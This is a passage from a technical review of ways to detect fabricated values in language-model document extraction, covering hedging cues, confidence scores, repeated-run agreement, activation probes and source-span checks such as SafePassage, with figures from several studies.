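| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The average over all ten models was 0.56 without a request for hedges, the same as in Sadi and colleagues' study, and 0.68 with one. Asking for hedges helps, but the benefit ranges from large for Claude Sonnet 4 to almost nothing for GPT-5. The scoring also counts a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so a high AUROC may reflect refusals as much as hedges.

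An extraction schema could ask for hedges by including a notes field where the model comments on doubtful values. These results suggest that such comments would be of some help in detecting fabrications by certain models, but none of these studies tested them on extracted fields.

### Whether uncertainty words match a model's confidence

A hedge could still be useful if a model used it in an unusual but consistent way. For example, a model might write "perhaps" whenever it was fairly sure, and a user who knew this could interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of questions, using a prompt that asked for hedges. For each hedge, they calculated the average confidence of the model in the sentences where the hedge appeared:

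MIC = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_S) / S

MIC stands for marker internal confidence, S is the number of sentences with that hedge, and c is the model's confidence in a sentence, estimated by asking the model the same question several more times and taking the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence.

The meaning of a hedge was fairly stable within one set of questions but less so between sets. Using a hedge's average confidence in one part of a question set to predict the model's confidence in another part gave an error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Between sets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. Different hedges also had similar averages, so a word such as "probably" may indicate much the same confidence as "possibly".

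For most models, the hedges ranked in a similar order from one set to the next. But much of that agreement came from Liu and Cohan's inclusion of "no hedge" in the ranking. When they removed it, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So for most purposes, it is useful to know whether the model hedged, but not which hedge it used.

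### Training models to hedge faithfully

Several groups have trained models to match their hedging to their confidence. They usually ask a model the same question many times, measure how consistent the answers are, and train it to hedge more strongly where the answers vary more. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) adds these hedges to a model's own answers and trains the model on the result. The method is meant to leave the content of the answers unchanged.

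Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 hedged answers to 200 questions from SimpleQA. When the model wasn't asked to hedge, training raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on the rest of SimpleQA. Asking the untrained model to hedge gave a higher AUROC on SimpleQA, 0.66.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, divide the task into two steps. They first train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence, and reward it when the scores match the consistency of its repeated answers. The model also has to predict how well its scores match. The accuracy of this prediction is

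Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

where F_gold is the share of sentences whose scores are close to the measured consistency and F_pred is the model's estimate of that share. Among answers with better-than-average scores, training gives more weight to those with a higher Z. In the second step, another language model rewrites the answer with hedges that suit the scores. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, without a loss of accuracy on the questions themselves.

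The second step is designed to let users change the style of the hedges without repeating the training. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also rewrites finished answers, using a dictionary that records how much confidence each hedge conveys. In both methods, the hedge expresses information that the system already has. An extraction system could store the confidence score in a separate field instead, which would avoid the vagueness of words like "probably".

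Even if this kind of training worked perfectly, a model could still state a fabrication without hedging, because the training matches the wording to the model's consistency, not to the document. If a model returns "David Renshaw" in every run, its measured confidence is high, so faithful hedging means giving the name without a hedge. Zhou and colleagues found that false statements can make a model more certain, so a planted detail would often get no hedge either.

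### Specific details, numbers and dates

An oddly exact detail can look suspicious to a careful reader. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HaluCheck, its collection of texts with planted errors. A language model altered a passage about the 1940s song "There! I've Said It Again" by adding that the December 1946 issue of *Variety* had confirmed the song's chart position and credited its unusual modulation for its success.

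Precision is a poor guide to whether a detail is fabricated, because false values can be as precise as true ones. The same passage also gives the record's catalogue number as 20-1638 instead of 20-1637, and its total run as 28 weeks instead of 29.

Precision is an even weaker cue in extraction, because the schema sets how precise a value must be. "2026-05-14" looks the same whether the model copied it or made it up. Precision helps reveal a fabrication only when the value is compared with the document. If the date is "in March" in a tribunal's letter and "2027-03-01" in the output, the model has added the day. A date field that requires a day makes this error more likely.

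The type of value may be a better guide than its precision. Qiu and colleagues used software to find the names, numbers and dates in model-written texts that earlier researchers had checked fact by fact. They then calculated what share of each type appeared in false statements. The share was relatively high for numbers and dates, and also notable for people and man-made objects, but they show the rates only in a chart, without exact figures. Their method counts every name or number in a false statement, even if the error is in another part of the statement.

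The models wrote these texts from memory, and exact dates are hard to recall that way. In extraction, the date is often on the page and the model only has to copy it, so the ranking could be different. A company could reasonably use the type of field to decide what to check first, such as amounts before cities, but this would not identify which amount the model invented.

Awkward language is no help either. Qiu and colleagues compared the perplexity of altered and unaltered texts, which is

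perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

and is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. In English, it was 12.14 for texts with errors and 11.05 for texts without. In Chinese, the figures were 16.74 and 16.67. Part of this similarity comes from the selection, since they kept only altered texts that several models had rated highly on criteria including fluency. Natural fabrications are likely to be fluent as well, since they too consist of probable tokens.

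They also asked 14 models to judge, without access to the sources, whether texts about real subjects contained errors. Half the texts did, and "uncertain" earned half a mark, so guessing would score 50%. Most models scored between 50% and 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 85%. The models could use their memory of the facts as well as the wording. Memory could not help with invented subjects, and GPT-5.4 answered "uncertain" for 92% of the English texts about them. A detector would be in a similar position if it saw only the name of an unknown judge extracted from a private case file.

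### Whether any cue holds across models and languages

In the studies of hedging, hedged answers are generally more likely to be wrong, but how much more likely varies too much for a general rule. Among the five models Sadi and colleagues tested, the share of wrong answers that contained no hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The relationship can also vary for a single model. In Tao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini's unprompted wording had an AUROC of 0.76 on SimpleQA but only 0.54 on NQ-Open. A company would therefore have to measure the relationship separately for each model and type of document.

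How confident an answer sounds also varies by language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers with different degrees of confidence in seven languages, and asked native speakers how confident each one sounded. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high ratings to the least confident answers, while Japanese speakers gave relatively low ratings to the most confident ones. Each language had at most ten raters and its own phrases, so it is hard to tell whether the speakers or the phrases caused the differences. Either way, an English list of hedges would not keep the same strengths in translation.

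They then tested 23 versions of open models on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. Averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, including hedges, English had a lower calibration error than every other language except French, where the difference was not significant. Confidence also separated right from wrong answers better in English than in French, Italian, Japanese or Chinese. These averages do not isolate hedges, but they don't support assuming that a cue tested in English will work equally well in other languages.

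A detector can also learn cues from examples instead of using a list. Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered samples from HaluCheck, and both became better at finding errors in that collection. On outside tests, the models improved on Chinese texts but got worse on English ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the outside tests contained different kinds of errors, so the patterns the models had learned no longer applied.

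## Confidence signals from the model and from repeated extraction

Besides looking at wording, an extraction system can give each value a numerical confidence score. The ways it can produce this score depend on how much access it has to the model.

| Signal | Access needed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Prompts | The confidence that a model states when asked about the value |
| Agreement | Several runs of the same prompt | The share of runs that return the value |
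| Log-probability and entropy | Token probabilities from the provider | How likely the value's tokens were, or how widely the model spread its probability |
| Internal activations | The model's weights | The output of a small classifier trained on numbers from inside the model |

Most studies of these signals count every wrong value as an error, so their AUROCs cover misread digits and misplaced values as well as fabricated details. A detector could do better or worse on fabrications alone.

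### Self-rated confidence

In self-rating, a model is asked how confident it is in each value it extracted, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, had GPT-4o rate its own extractions from invoices this way, with a description of what each range of the scale meant. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.692. The typical failure of self-rating is that nearly every value gets a high score. In this test, a threshold of 50 would have accepted every value, although about 27% of them were wrong.

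Asking for confidence scores with several differently worded prompts can work better than asking once. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, describe CONSTRUCT, a system that sends the document, the schema and the finished output to a second model five times. With some prompts, the model gives one score for the whole output, and with others it scores each field. With a third kind, it lists doubtful fields before giving the overall score, and CONSTRUCT then assigns 0.1 to each listed field and 0.9 to every other field. A field's final score is the average of its scores across the prompts.

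To turn field scores into a score for the whole document, CONSTRUCT uses the harmonic mean,

S_doc = n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/Sₙ)

where n is the number of fields and S₁ to Sₙ are their scores. This mean stays low if any field has a low score. In one example, an invoice dated 12 February 2024 has a total of $1,530.00, but the output gives the date as 31 February and the total as 1530.50. The four field scores are 0.99 for the vendor, 0.03 for the date, 0.16 for the total and 0.98 for the currency. Their ordinary average is 0.54, while their harmonic mean is about 0.10.

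Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on outputs from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini as the rater. CONSTRUCT ranked errors better than the alternatives on all four datasets. Among the simpler methods, a separate request for each field worked better than one request for all fields, but it becomes expensive when a schema has 50 fields. The results come from the company that develops CONSTRUCT.

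A rater can still repeat the extractor's mistake. It may misread the same digit, or accept "David Renshaw" as the judge in Leeds because the name looks plausible and nothing in the notice contradicts it. To catch the invented name, the rater has to check that it appears nowhere in the notice, which is much harder than spotting an impossible date such as 31 February.

### Agreement across repeated runs

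If a model is guessing, it may guess differently next time. A program can run the same extraction N times at a temperature above zero and calculate

agreement = (number of runs that return the value) / N

Kumar tried this with five runs and got an AUROC of 0.744, slightly better than self-rating, but it took five times the compute of a single extraction. Five runs allow only six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so many extracted values get the same score and a user can't rank them against each other.

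Counting identical answers works poorly for free text because a model can express the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study from the bank BNY, give the formula as

SE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

where K is the number of groups and p₁ to p_K are the shares of answers in each group. Suppose a model answers the question "Who will preside in Leeds?" ten times in full sentences. Six answers name David Renshaw in different words, three name someone else and one says that the notice gives no name. The semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten named Renshaw, it would be zero. Without grouping, ten differently worded sentences about Renshaw would get the maximum score of 2.30, the same as ten different names.

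An extraction schema already removes most differences in wording, so grouping answers by meaning adds little. It can also hide differences that matter. Pawar and colleagues group answers whose vector representations are similar enough. "14 May" and "15 May" are nearly the same by that measure, so the method can group a correct hearing date with a wrong one.

In their test on 154 handwritten cheques, GPT-5.4 read each cheque 20 times, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, and one misread digit can change the amount without moving the answer into another group. A related measure that uses the degree of similarity between answers instead of grouping them reached 0.774. Kumar left semantic entropy out of the invoice comparison because a field needs an exact or nearly exact match. For dates and amounts, it makes more sense to convert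 every answer to one format and count the distinct values.

### Why repeated runs can agree on the same invention

Repeating an extraction changes only the random choice of tokens. If a model has a 95% chance of writing "David Renshaw" in the judge field, five runs will all return that name 77% of the time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term self-consistent error for a wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly. They asked models trivia and science questions and took each model's most likely answer plus 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a self-consistent error when all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Agreement between runs may therefore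 become a weaker safeguard as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be the same in every run.

On four models, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The poor result on self-consistent errors follows almost entirely from their definition, since no correct answer can be more consistent than an error the model repeats every time. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability of the word "True" as the score, worked somewhat better on these errors, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75.

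A different model is less likely to repeat the error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing two models may therefore be a better use of money than running one model twice. But the models answered these questions from memory. In extraction, a bad scan could cause errors in both models.

Tong and colleagues provide some evidence on how many errors repetition could expose. They sorted models' errors by probable cause, including errors on DROP, a set of questions about supplied passages. About 24% of the DROP errors came from missing knowledge and 10% from unstable reasoning, and answers tend to vary from run to run in both cases. Another 57% arose because something in the context led the model to the wrong answer even though it had the knowledge to answer correctly, and these errors can stay the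 same across runs. The categories are rough, and DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic, so the shares for simple extraction could be quite different.

### Token log-probabilities and entropy

Token probabilities need no extra run if the provider makes them available. The simplest score for a token is its negative log-probability, which is higher for less likely tokens. Entropy also takes the alternatives into account. For the token at position i, it is

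Hᵢ = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

The sum runs over every token v that the model could have written at that position. If "David" had a probability of 50%, its log-probability is the same whether "Daniel" had the other 50% or hundreds of names shared it, but the entropy is higher if hundreds of names shared it.

A value usually consists of several tokens, and averaging their scores can hide a low score on one of them. Suppose a date has six tokens, five with a probability of 99% and one, the day, with 50%. The average log-probability is about −0.12, or 88% per token, which makes the date look fairly safe. The lowest token probability, 50%, shows that the model was unsure of the day. Kumar's simple baseline used the average and had an AUROC of 0.705 on the invoices. Goh and Mueller found that the average worked well for some models and badly for others.

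Getting token probabilities from models is a growing problem. Goh and Mueller could not get log-probabilities from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro when they ran their tests, and they note that Anthropic's models don't expose them either. Pawar and colleagues could get the probability of only one candidate per token from GPT-5.4, which is too few to calculate entropy.

Pawar and colleagues could still measure how much the average log-probability varied between runs. This variation alone gave an AUROC of 0.812 on the cheques where semantic entropy was at chance. The probabilities can therefore reveal uncertainty about a digit when grouping the answers hides it. However, they don't reliably catch repeated errors. Pawar and colleagues found that when all the runs fell into one group and the answer was wrong, 21% to 56% of the answers, depending on the dataset, looked more certain than the median correct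 answer on a score combining entropy with variation between runs.

They also trained classifiers on both kinds of signal. The classifiers were best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, more than any other family of methods. But they need labelled examples from the task at hand, and the tests were too small to establish a clear winner on any dataset.

Token probabilities are particularly poor at revealing errors from misread pages. Suppose an invoice has a total of £1,530 with a smudged 3, and the text-recognition software records £1,580. The model then copies "1580" from the text it was given, so every token has a probability close to 1. Any uncertainty about the digit was in the recognition software, which passed on only its most likely reading. A planted detail has the same effect. A model that works directly from the image can also give the wrong digit a high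 probability if its visual processing turns the smudge into a clear 8.

### How well token uncertainty locates fabricated entities

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether token scores can identify the exact words that are false. Its dataset, HalluEntity, consists of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 annotated entities. GPT-4o matched existing true-or-false labels for short factual statements to the words in the biographies, and the researchers checked and corrected the results. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is correct but the place is false.

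About 15% of the entities are false. Entities here include phrases such as "strategic thinking" and even words such as "he" and "on", which always count as correct.

Seventeen other models then calculated the probability of each token in the biographies. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with precision and recall measured at the threshold with the best F1.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
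|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Log-probability adjusted for alternatives with the same meaning | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| Log-probability weighted by importance to the sentence | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Since 15% of the entities are false, flagging everything would give a precision of 15%. Log-probability and entropy barely improve on that.

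Focus, the best method, scores only names, numbers and other key words. It adds each word's log-probability and entropy together, adjusts for how rare the word is, and raises the word's score if earlier words looked suspicious. Even so, more than three in five of its flags are wrong. It tends to flag names simply because they are names, including correct ones such as the film title *A Bronx Tale*. Using a larger model to calculate the probabilities rarely helped.

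A word's position in the sentence also makes confidence less reliable as a signal. The models were least certain about the first words of a sentence, but false details were most common at the end. Of the first six words in a sentence, 9% were false, compared with 36% of the last six. A name at the beginning can therefore look suspicious only because many people could have been the subject, while an invented place at the end can escape detection because it fits the words before it.

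These results probably understate how well token scores work in extraction. The models had no source document, so a correct but unusual name was hard to predict. When the source contains the name, a model can copy it with high probability, and an invented name may stand out more. Kumar's higher figure of 0.705 fits this explanation, but that test also differed in the model, the text and the kinds of error.

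### Classifiers trained on internal activations

While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether something is wrong. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. For each token i, the probe calculates

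pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the list of activations from a layer near the end of the model, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The score for a whole name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year.

To create the training labels, Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the entities in long answers written by other models, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two labels as hallucinations. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50 entities. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia text, the labelling process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probes therefore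 learned from labels with many mistakes, and the same mistakes affect the test scores.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the table gives AUROCs for the 70B model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters inside the model that researchers train together with the probe.

| Test | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
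| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data contained neither the medical questions nor any mathematics problems, so the probes learned more than a list of suspicious names. Obeso and colleagues also trained probes on five models and applied each to text written by the other four. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. A company could therefore run a closed model's output through an open model and apply a probe there. AUROC fell further, by about 0.10, when probes trained on short answers were applied to long ones.

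The best probe caught 72% of the false entities in long factual answers, at a threshold that also wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. If 5% of all entities were false, only about 27% of the flagged ones would be false. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for practical use.

A further difficulty for extraction is that these probes were trained to detect whether a claim is true, not whether it is faithful to a supplied document. If David Renshaw is in fact a judge in Leeds, a probe might fail to flag his name even though the notice never mentions it. It might also flag Helen Marsh, whose name the model copied correctly, because web searches for private individuals often find nothing and the training labels treated such cases as hallucinations. Nobody has tested these two examples, but the labels make both mistakes plausible. Obeso and colleagues mention earlier probes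 that look for content inconsistent with a source document, which is closer to what extraction needs.

Activations also helped detect self-consistent errors, though less than other errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained and tested on the same kind of question detected them with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Adding the activations of a second model that read the same answer raised the AUROCs to 0.81 to 0.93.

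### Activations on business documents

*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting company Quantiphi, applies the idea to extraction. Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, extracts the values. A small open model, Qwen3-VL 4B, then receives the page and the values and marks where each value appears. A classifier reads the small model's activations as it writes the coordinates and separately estimates the probability that the value is right and the probability that the marked location is right.

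On invoices and forms like those used in training, a classifier using only the small model's log-probabilities detected wrong values with an AUROC of 0.730. Adding the model's activations raised this to 0.914. On two new types of document, the classifier with activations had an AUROC of 0.543 for notices about large shareholdings and 0.795 for registrations of foreign agents. A detector that works well on invoices could therefore do little better than chance on another type of document.

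The activations still contained the information, but the classifier relied on the wrong pattern. A simple classifier trained on the new documents reached an AUROC of 0.911 for judging locations, compared with 0.493 for one trained on the old documents. Continuing the original training with about 120 labelled fields from each new document type raised the AUROC for locations from 0.641 to 0.905 on the shareholding notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registrations. These gains are in judging the location of the evidence, so they may not carry over to judging the values. Harikrishnan and colleagues say that fabricated values were too rare in their data to study.

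### ExtractConf

ExtractConf, the system that Kumar proposes in *Beyond Logprobs*, combines the model's own signals with evidence from the page. It works in five steps:

1. A call to GPT-4o, named Hunter, receives the fields and looks for a value for each one. It returns the values, their log-probabilities and the text near each value.
2. Another call to GPT-4o, named Mapper, goes through the document and lists the values it contains for the target fields. It can leave out a field for which it finds nothing.
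3. Amazon's text-recognition software, Textract, reads the page separately and returns each word with its position and a confidence score.
4. Software compares the results. It measures whether Hunter and Mapper agree, how far apart on the page they found the value, how well the value matches the recognized words and how sharp that part of the image is.
5. A classifier made of many small decision trees combines 40 such measurements into a score from 0 to 1.

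With the Leeds notice, Hunter might return "David Renshaw" because the schema has a field for a judge. Mapper would probably list the date and the city but no judge, and Textract would not find the word "Renshaw". Running Hunter again might only produce the same name.

Kumar trained the classifier on 1,072 values from DocILE, a collection of business invoices, and tested it on another 267.

| Method | AUROC |
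|---|---|
| Self-rating | 0.692 |
| Average log-probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier using only log-probabilities and entropy | 0.880 |
| Classifier using only text-recognition signals | 0.896 |
| Classifier using everything except Mapper | 0.911 |
| Full ExtractConf | 0.928 |

The full system is clearly better than the three simple scores. Most of the improvement comes from a classifier trained on log-probabilities and entropy, which reaches an AUROC of 0.880 without a second reading of the document. The classifier benefits from labelled examples, the type of each field and details such as the lowest token probability, none of which the simple average can use. Adding Mapper at the end raises the AUROC by only 0.017, which could be due to chance because the test set contains only about 71 wrong values.

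The text-recognition signals did better than log-probabilities by only 0.016. That gap is also too small to support Kumar's general conclusion that documents, not models, cause extraction errors. Misread pages are still a good reason to include these signals.

One of Kumar's headline results, 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts the most trusted 80% of values, cannot be right as stated. Only 73.4% of the test values were correct, so even a perfect ranking would give about 92% accuracy at that coverage. Elsewhere, the paper gives 99.1% as the accuracy in the "top confidence band", which is possible if that band is narrower.

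The raw scores were also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.199. Adjusting them on separate labelled data reduced the error to 0.034. On 828 values from shop receipts, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.858 without retraining, but calibrating its scores required labelled receipts.

Kumar works for Perfios, a financial software company, and tested only English-language business documents. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer extractor would probably make fewer and different errors. Kumar also counts all wrong values together. He designed Mapper partly to expose values that Hunter makes up for missing fields, but gives no separate result for them, so the 0.928 does not measure how well ExtractConf detects fabricated details.

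## Checking each extracted value against the source text

Source checks require the model to return each value with a source span, the exact passage in the document that is meant to support it. Software or a second model then tests whether the span exists and whether it supports the value. A confidence score estimates whether a value is right but doesn't show where in the document it came from. An invented judge should fail the source check even if the name has a high confidence score, because no passage in the notice names him.

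### How SafePassage works

Barrow and colleagues call a span a "safe passage" if it exists in the document and supports the extracted value. Their system, SafePassage, looks for safe passages in three steps:

1. The model fills in a schema in which every item has an extra entry called "context". There it copies the words that support the value.
2. Software finds the stretch of the document that best matches the copied words, and discards the value if the match is too poor.
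3. A second model reads that stretch of the document and judges whether it supports the value.

An exact text search is not enough for the second step, because models don't always copy perfectly. Even with the best models tested, it failed to find 5 to 10% of the copied spans. Some differences were trivial, such as a stray space that the model removed, but others were more serious. In one case, a decision listed two hearing dates after one heading, and the model copied the heading and the second date but left out the first.

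SafePassage therefore uses Smith–Waterman alignment, a method published in 1981 for comparing molecular sequences. It lines up two strings, allowing for gaps and mismatched characters, and finds the stretch where they agree best. The alignment score is

s = M / L

where L is the length of the aligned stretch, including gaps, and M is the number of characters that match. SafePassage keeps the value if s is at least 0.6. In the paper's example, a decision contains "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012" and the model copies "date of hearing January 17, 2012". The aligned stretch is 35 characters long. The copy lacks "(s)" and has a capital J, so 31 characters match and the score is 31/35, or 0.886.

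For the third step, Barrow and colleagues tried two kinds of scorer. The first is an entailment model, a small model that classifies whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. It receives a passage from the document and a short statement such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17", and returns the probability that the passage entails the statement. The second is a large language model, GPT-4.1, which they asked whether the evidence is sufficient.

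The Leeds notice shows why both tests are necessary. Suppose the extraction model returns David Renshaw as the judge and quotes "The presiding judge David Renshaw will open the hearing at 10 a.m." as evidence. The notice contains this sentence without the name. If the alignment covers the whole sentence, 52 of 66 characters match, which gives a score of 0.79. A threshold low enough to let through bad scans therefore also lets through an invented name. The third step should still catch the error, because the scorer uses the notice's own sentence, which contains no name, instead of the model's copy.

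| Judge returned | Span copied by the model | Alignment score | Does the notice's text support the value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Renshaw | "The presiding judge David Renshaw will open the hearing at 10 a.m." | 0.79 | No |
| David Renshaw | "The presiding judge will open the hearing at 10 a.m." | 1.00 | No |
| Helen Marsh | "the appeal of Helen Marsh" | 1.00 | No, she is the appellant |
| Helen Marsh | "Helen Marsh" | 1.00 | The span is too short to tell |

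The last row describes a realistic risk. Barrow and colleagues prompted the model for a minimal context, meaning the value and one or two neighbouring words. Short spans are easier to copy correctly, but they can leave out the words that would show a person's role.

### Results on Canadian refugee decisions

Nine language models extracted dates, places, organizations, judges and types of hearing from 1,000 Canadian refugee decisions. Human annotators judged 1,500 of the extracted items. Barrow and colleagues used up to 500 of these judgements, about two hours' work, to train some of the scorers. In the table, precision and recall refer to flagging unsafe passages.

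| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model without further training | 0.319 | 0.210 |
| HHEM 2.1, an existing hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.878 | 0.782 |
| Entailment model trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 0.937 | 0.705 |
| Entailment model trained on 500 human labels | 0.950 | 0.724 |
| Entailment model trained on both | 0.928 | 0.857 |

The small model beat GPT-4.1 only after training on the same kinds of field from the same kind of document. Without that training, it missed four in five unsafe passages, and two-thirds of its flags were wrong. A company that runs a downloaded entailment model on its invoices without further training should expect results closer to the first row than the last. Training is cheap, though, and so is running the trained model. Barrow and colleagues put its cost per value at about one two-thousandth of GPT-4.1's.

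The paper's summary states that SafePassage "reduces hallucinations by up to 85%". This figure is the recall of the best of six scorers (hence "up to"), which flagged about 86% of the unsafe passages (0.857). A passage can count as unsafe even if the extracted value is correct. In one example, a model returned "Canada" as a place and gave "refugee protection division" as its evidence. Canada is presumably correct for a Canadian refugee decision, but it counts as a hallucination because the span does not support it. Barrow and colleagues don't report how many of the unsafe passages contained invented values, so the system could catch more or less than 86% of fabrications.

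The precision also depends on how often the extractor makes mistakes. The best extractor, OpenAI's o4-mini, had grounded support for about 95% of its values. The paper doesn't give the share of test items that were unsafe, but if it was 20%, the best scorer wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the safe ones. With that false-flag rate, only about 73% of its flags on o4-mini's output would be correct.

### A second prompt as critic

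A simpler design skips the span and has a language model check each value against the whole text. Assi, Karabadji and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, tested this design on 75 biomedical abstracts. A model first listed relations between given genes, diseases and drugs. A second prompt then had a model act as a critic and check whether the text explicitly supported each relation. The prompt included reminders to look for negation, speculation and relations listed in the wrong direction. The system kept only the relations the critic marked correct. For instance, it removed the claim that metformin treats certain patients, because the text stated that metformin was not recommended for them.

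The main result, 58.5% fewer false positives, comes from Llama 3.2, a small model given no examples of the desired output. The table also includes the number of correct relations before and after the critic, calculated from the published precision and false positives.

| Extractor | False positives | Correct relations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, no example | 1,089 → 452 | about 57 → 39 | 5.0% → 7.9% |
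| Llama 3.2, one example | 395 → 234 | about 59 → 52 | 13.0% → 18.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95 → 7 | about 47 → 20 | 33.1% → 74.1% |

In the headline case, the critic also removed about a third of the correct relations, and recall fell from 9.0% to 6.2%. Claude's critic was much better at removing errors but discarded more than half of the correct relations, which implies that recall fell from 7.4% to about 3%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the critic removed only 11% of the false positives. Adding one example to the extraction prompt reduced Llama's false positives by more than the critic did, without losing any correct relations.

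The number of false positives is also a poor measure of fabrication here. Assi and colleagues found that many of these false positives were real relations with the wrong label, such as "results in" where the reference has "positive correlation". A critic that removes them enforces the schema's vocabulary but doesn't remove fabricated relations.

### Quotes with permission to abstain

Other designs try to prevent fabrication by requiring the model to support each answer with a quotation. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) uses this approach to collect facts about public datasets on how batteries age. For each field, such as the battery's chemistry or the test temperature, the model must either quote the source word for word or mark the value as not stated. The prompt forbids the model from filling gaps with general knowledge, for example by guessing the chemistry from the dataset's name.

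The model first reads the web page where the dataset is published. Software deletes any value whose quotation does not appear on that page. The model then reads the accompanying research paper only for fields that are still empty or doubtful. Any conflict between the page and the paper goes to a human reviewer.

In *BatteryLake*, Zhu and colleagues define a valid answer as one whose quotation occurs in the source and entails the value, but their automatic check tests only the first condition. They expect the check to turn most hallucinations into detectable failures. They report no fabrication rate, however, so the paper is evidence that the design is feasible, but not that it is effective. *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking financial answers, also requires the quotation to contain the number it supports. This rules out invented quotations, but a number from the source can still be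 given the wrong period or unit.

Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, measured the errors that remain when a model can abstain and must quote its source. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b fill 53 fields from abstracts of case reports on sarcoma, a group of rare cancers. The model could answer that a fact was not mentioned, but had to support any other answer with a quotation that software could find in the abstract. In a sample of 100 abstracts, the output was wrong in 57 (5.1%) of the 1,116 fields that had a value in the output, the reference or both. In 34 of those 57, the model had still filled a field that was empty in the reference.

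The retries may be one reason. When a check failed, the software returned the error to the model and let it try again, up to three times in all. A model that returned a wrong value can keep that value on the next attempt and attach a real span of the source text to it. The study does not report how often this happened.

### Matching citations in court judgments

Source checks work best when a value has a standard form. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, extracted the legal issues and citations from about 330,000 Italian tax judgments with the model DeepSeek V3. Their filter accepts a cited law or case if it passes any of three tests:

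- The citation appears in the judgment, ignoring punctuation, spaces and capitals.
- Citation software assigns it the same official identifier as a reference in the judgment.
- Its number appears in the judgment with its year within 100 characters.

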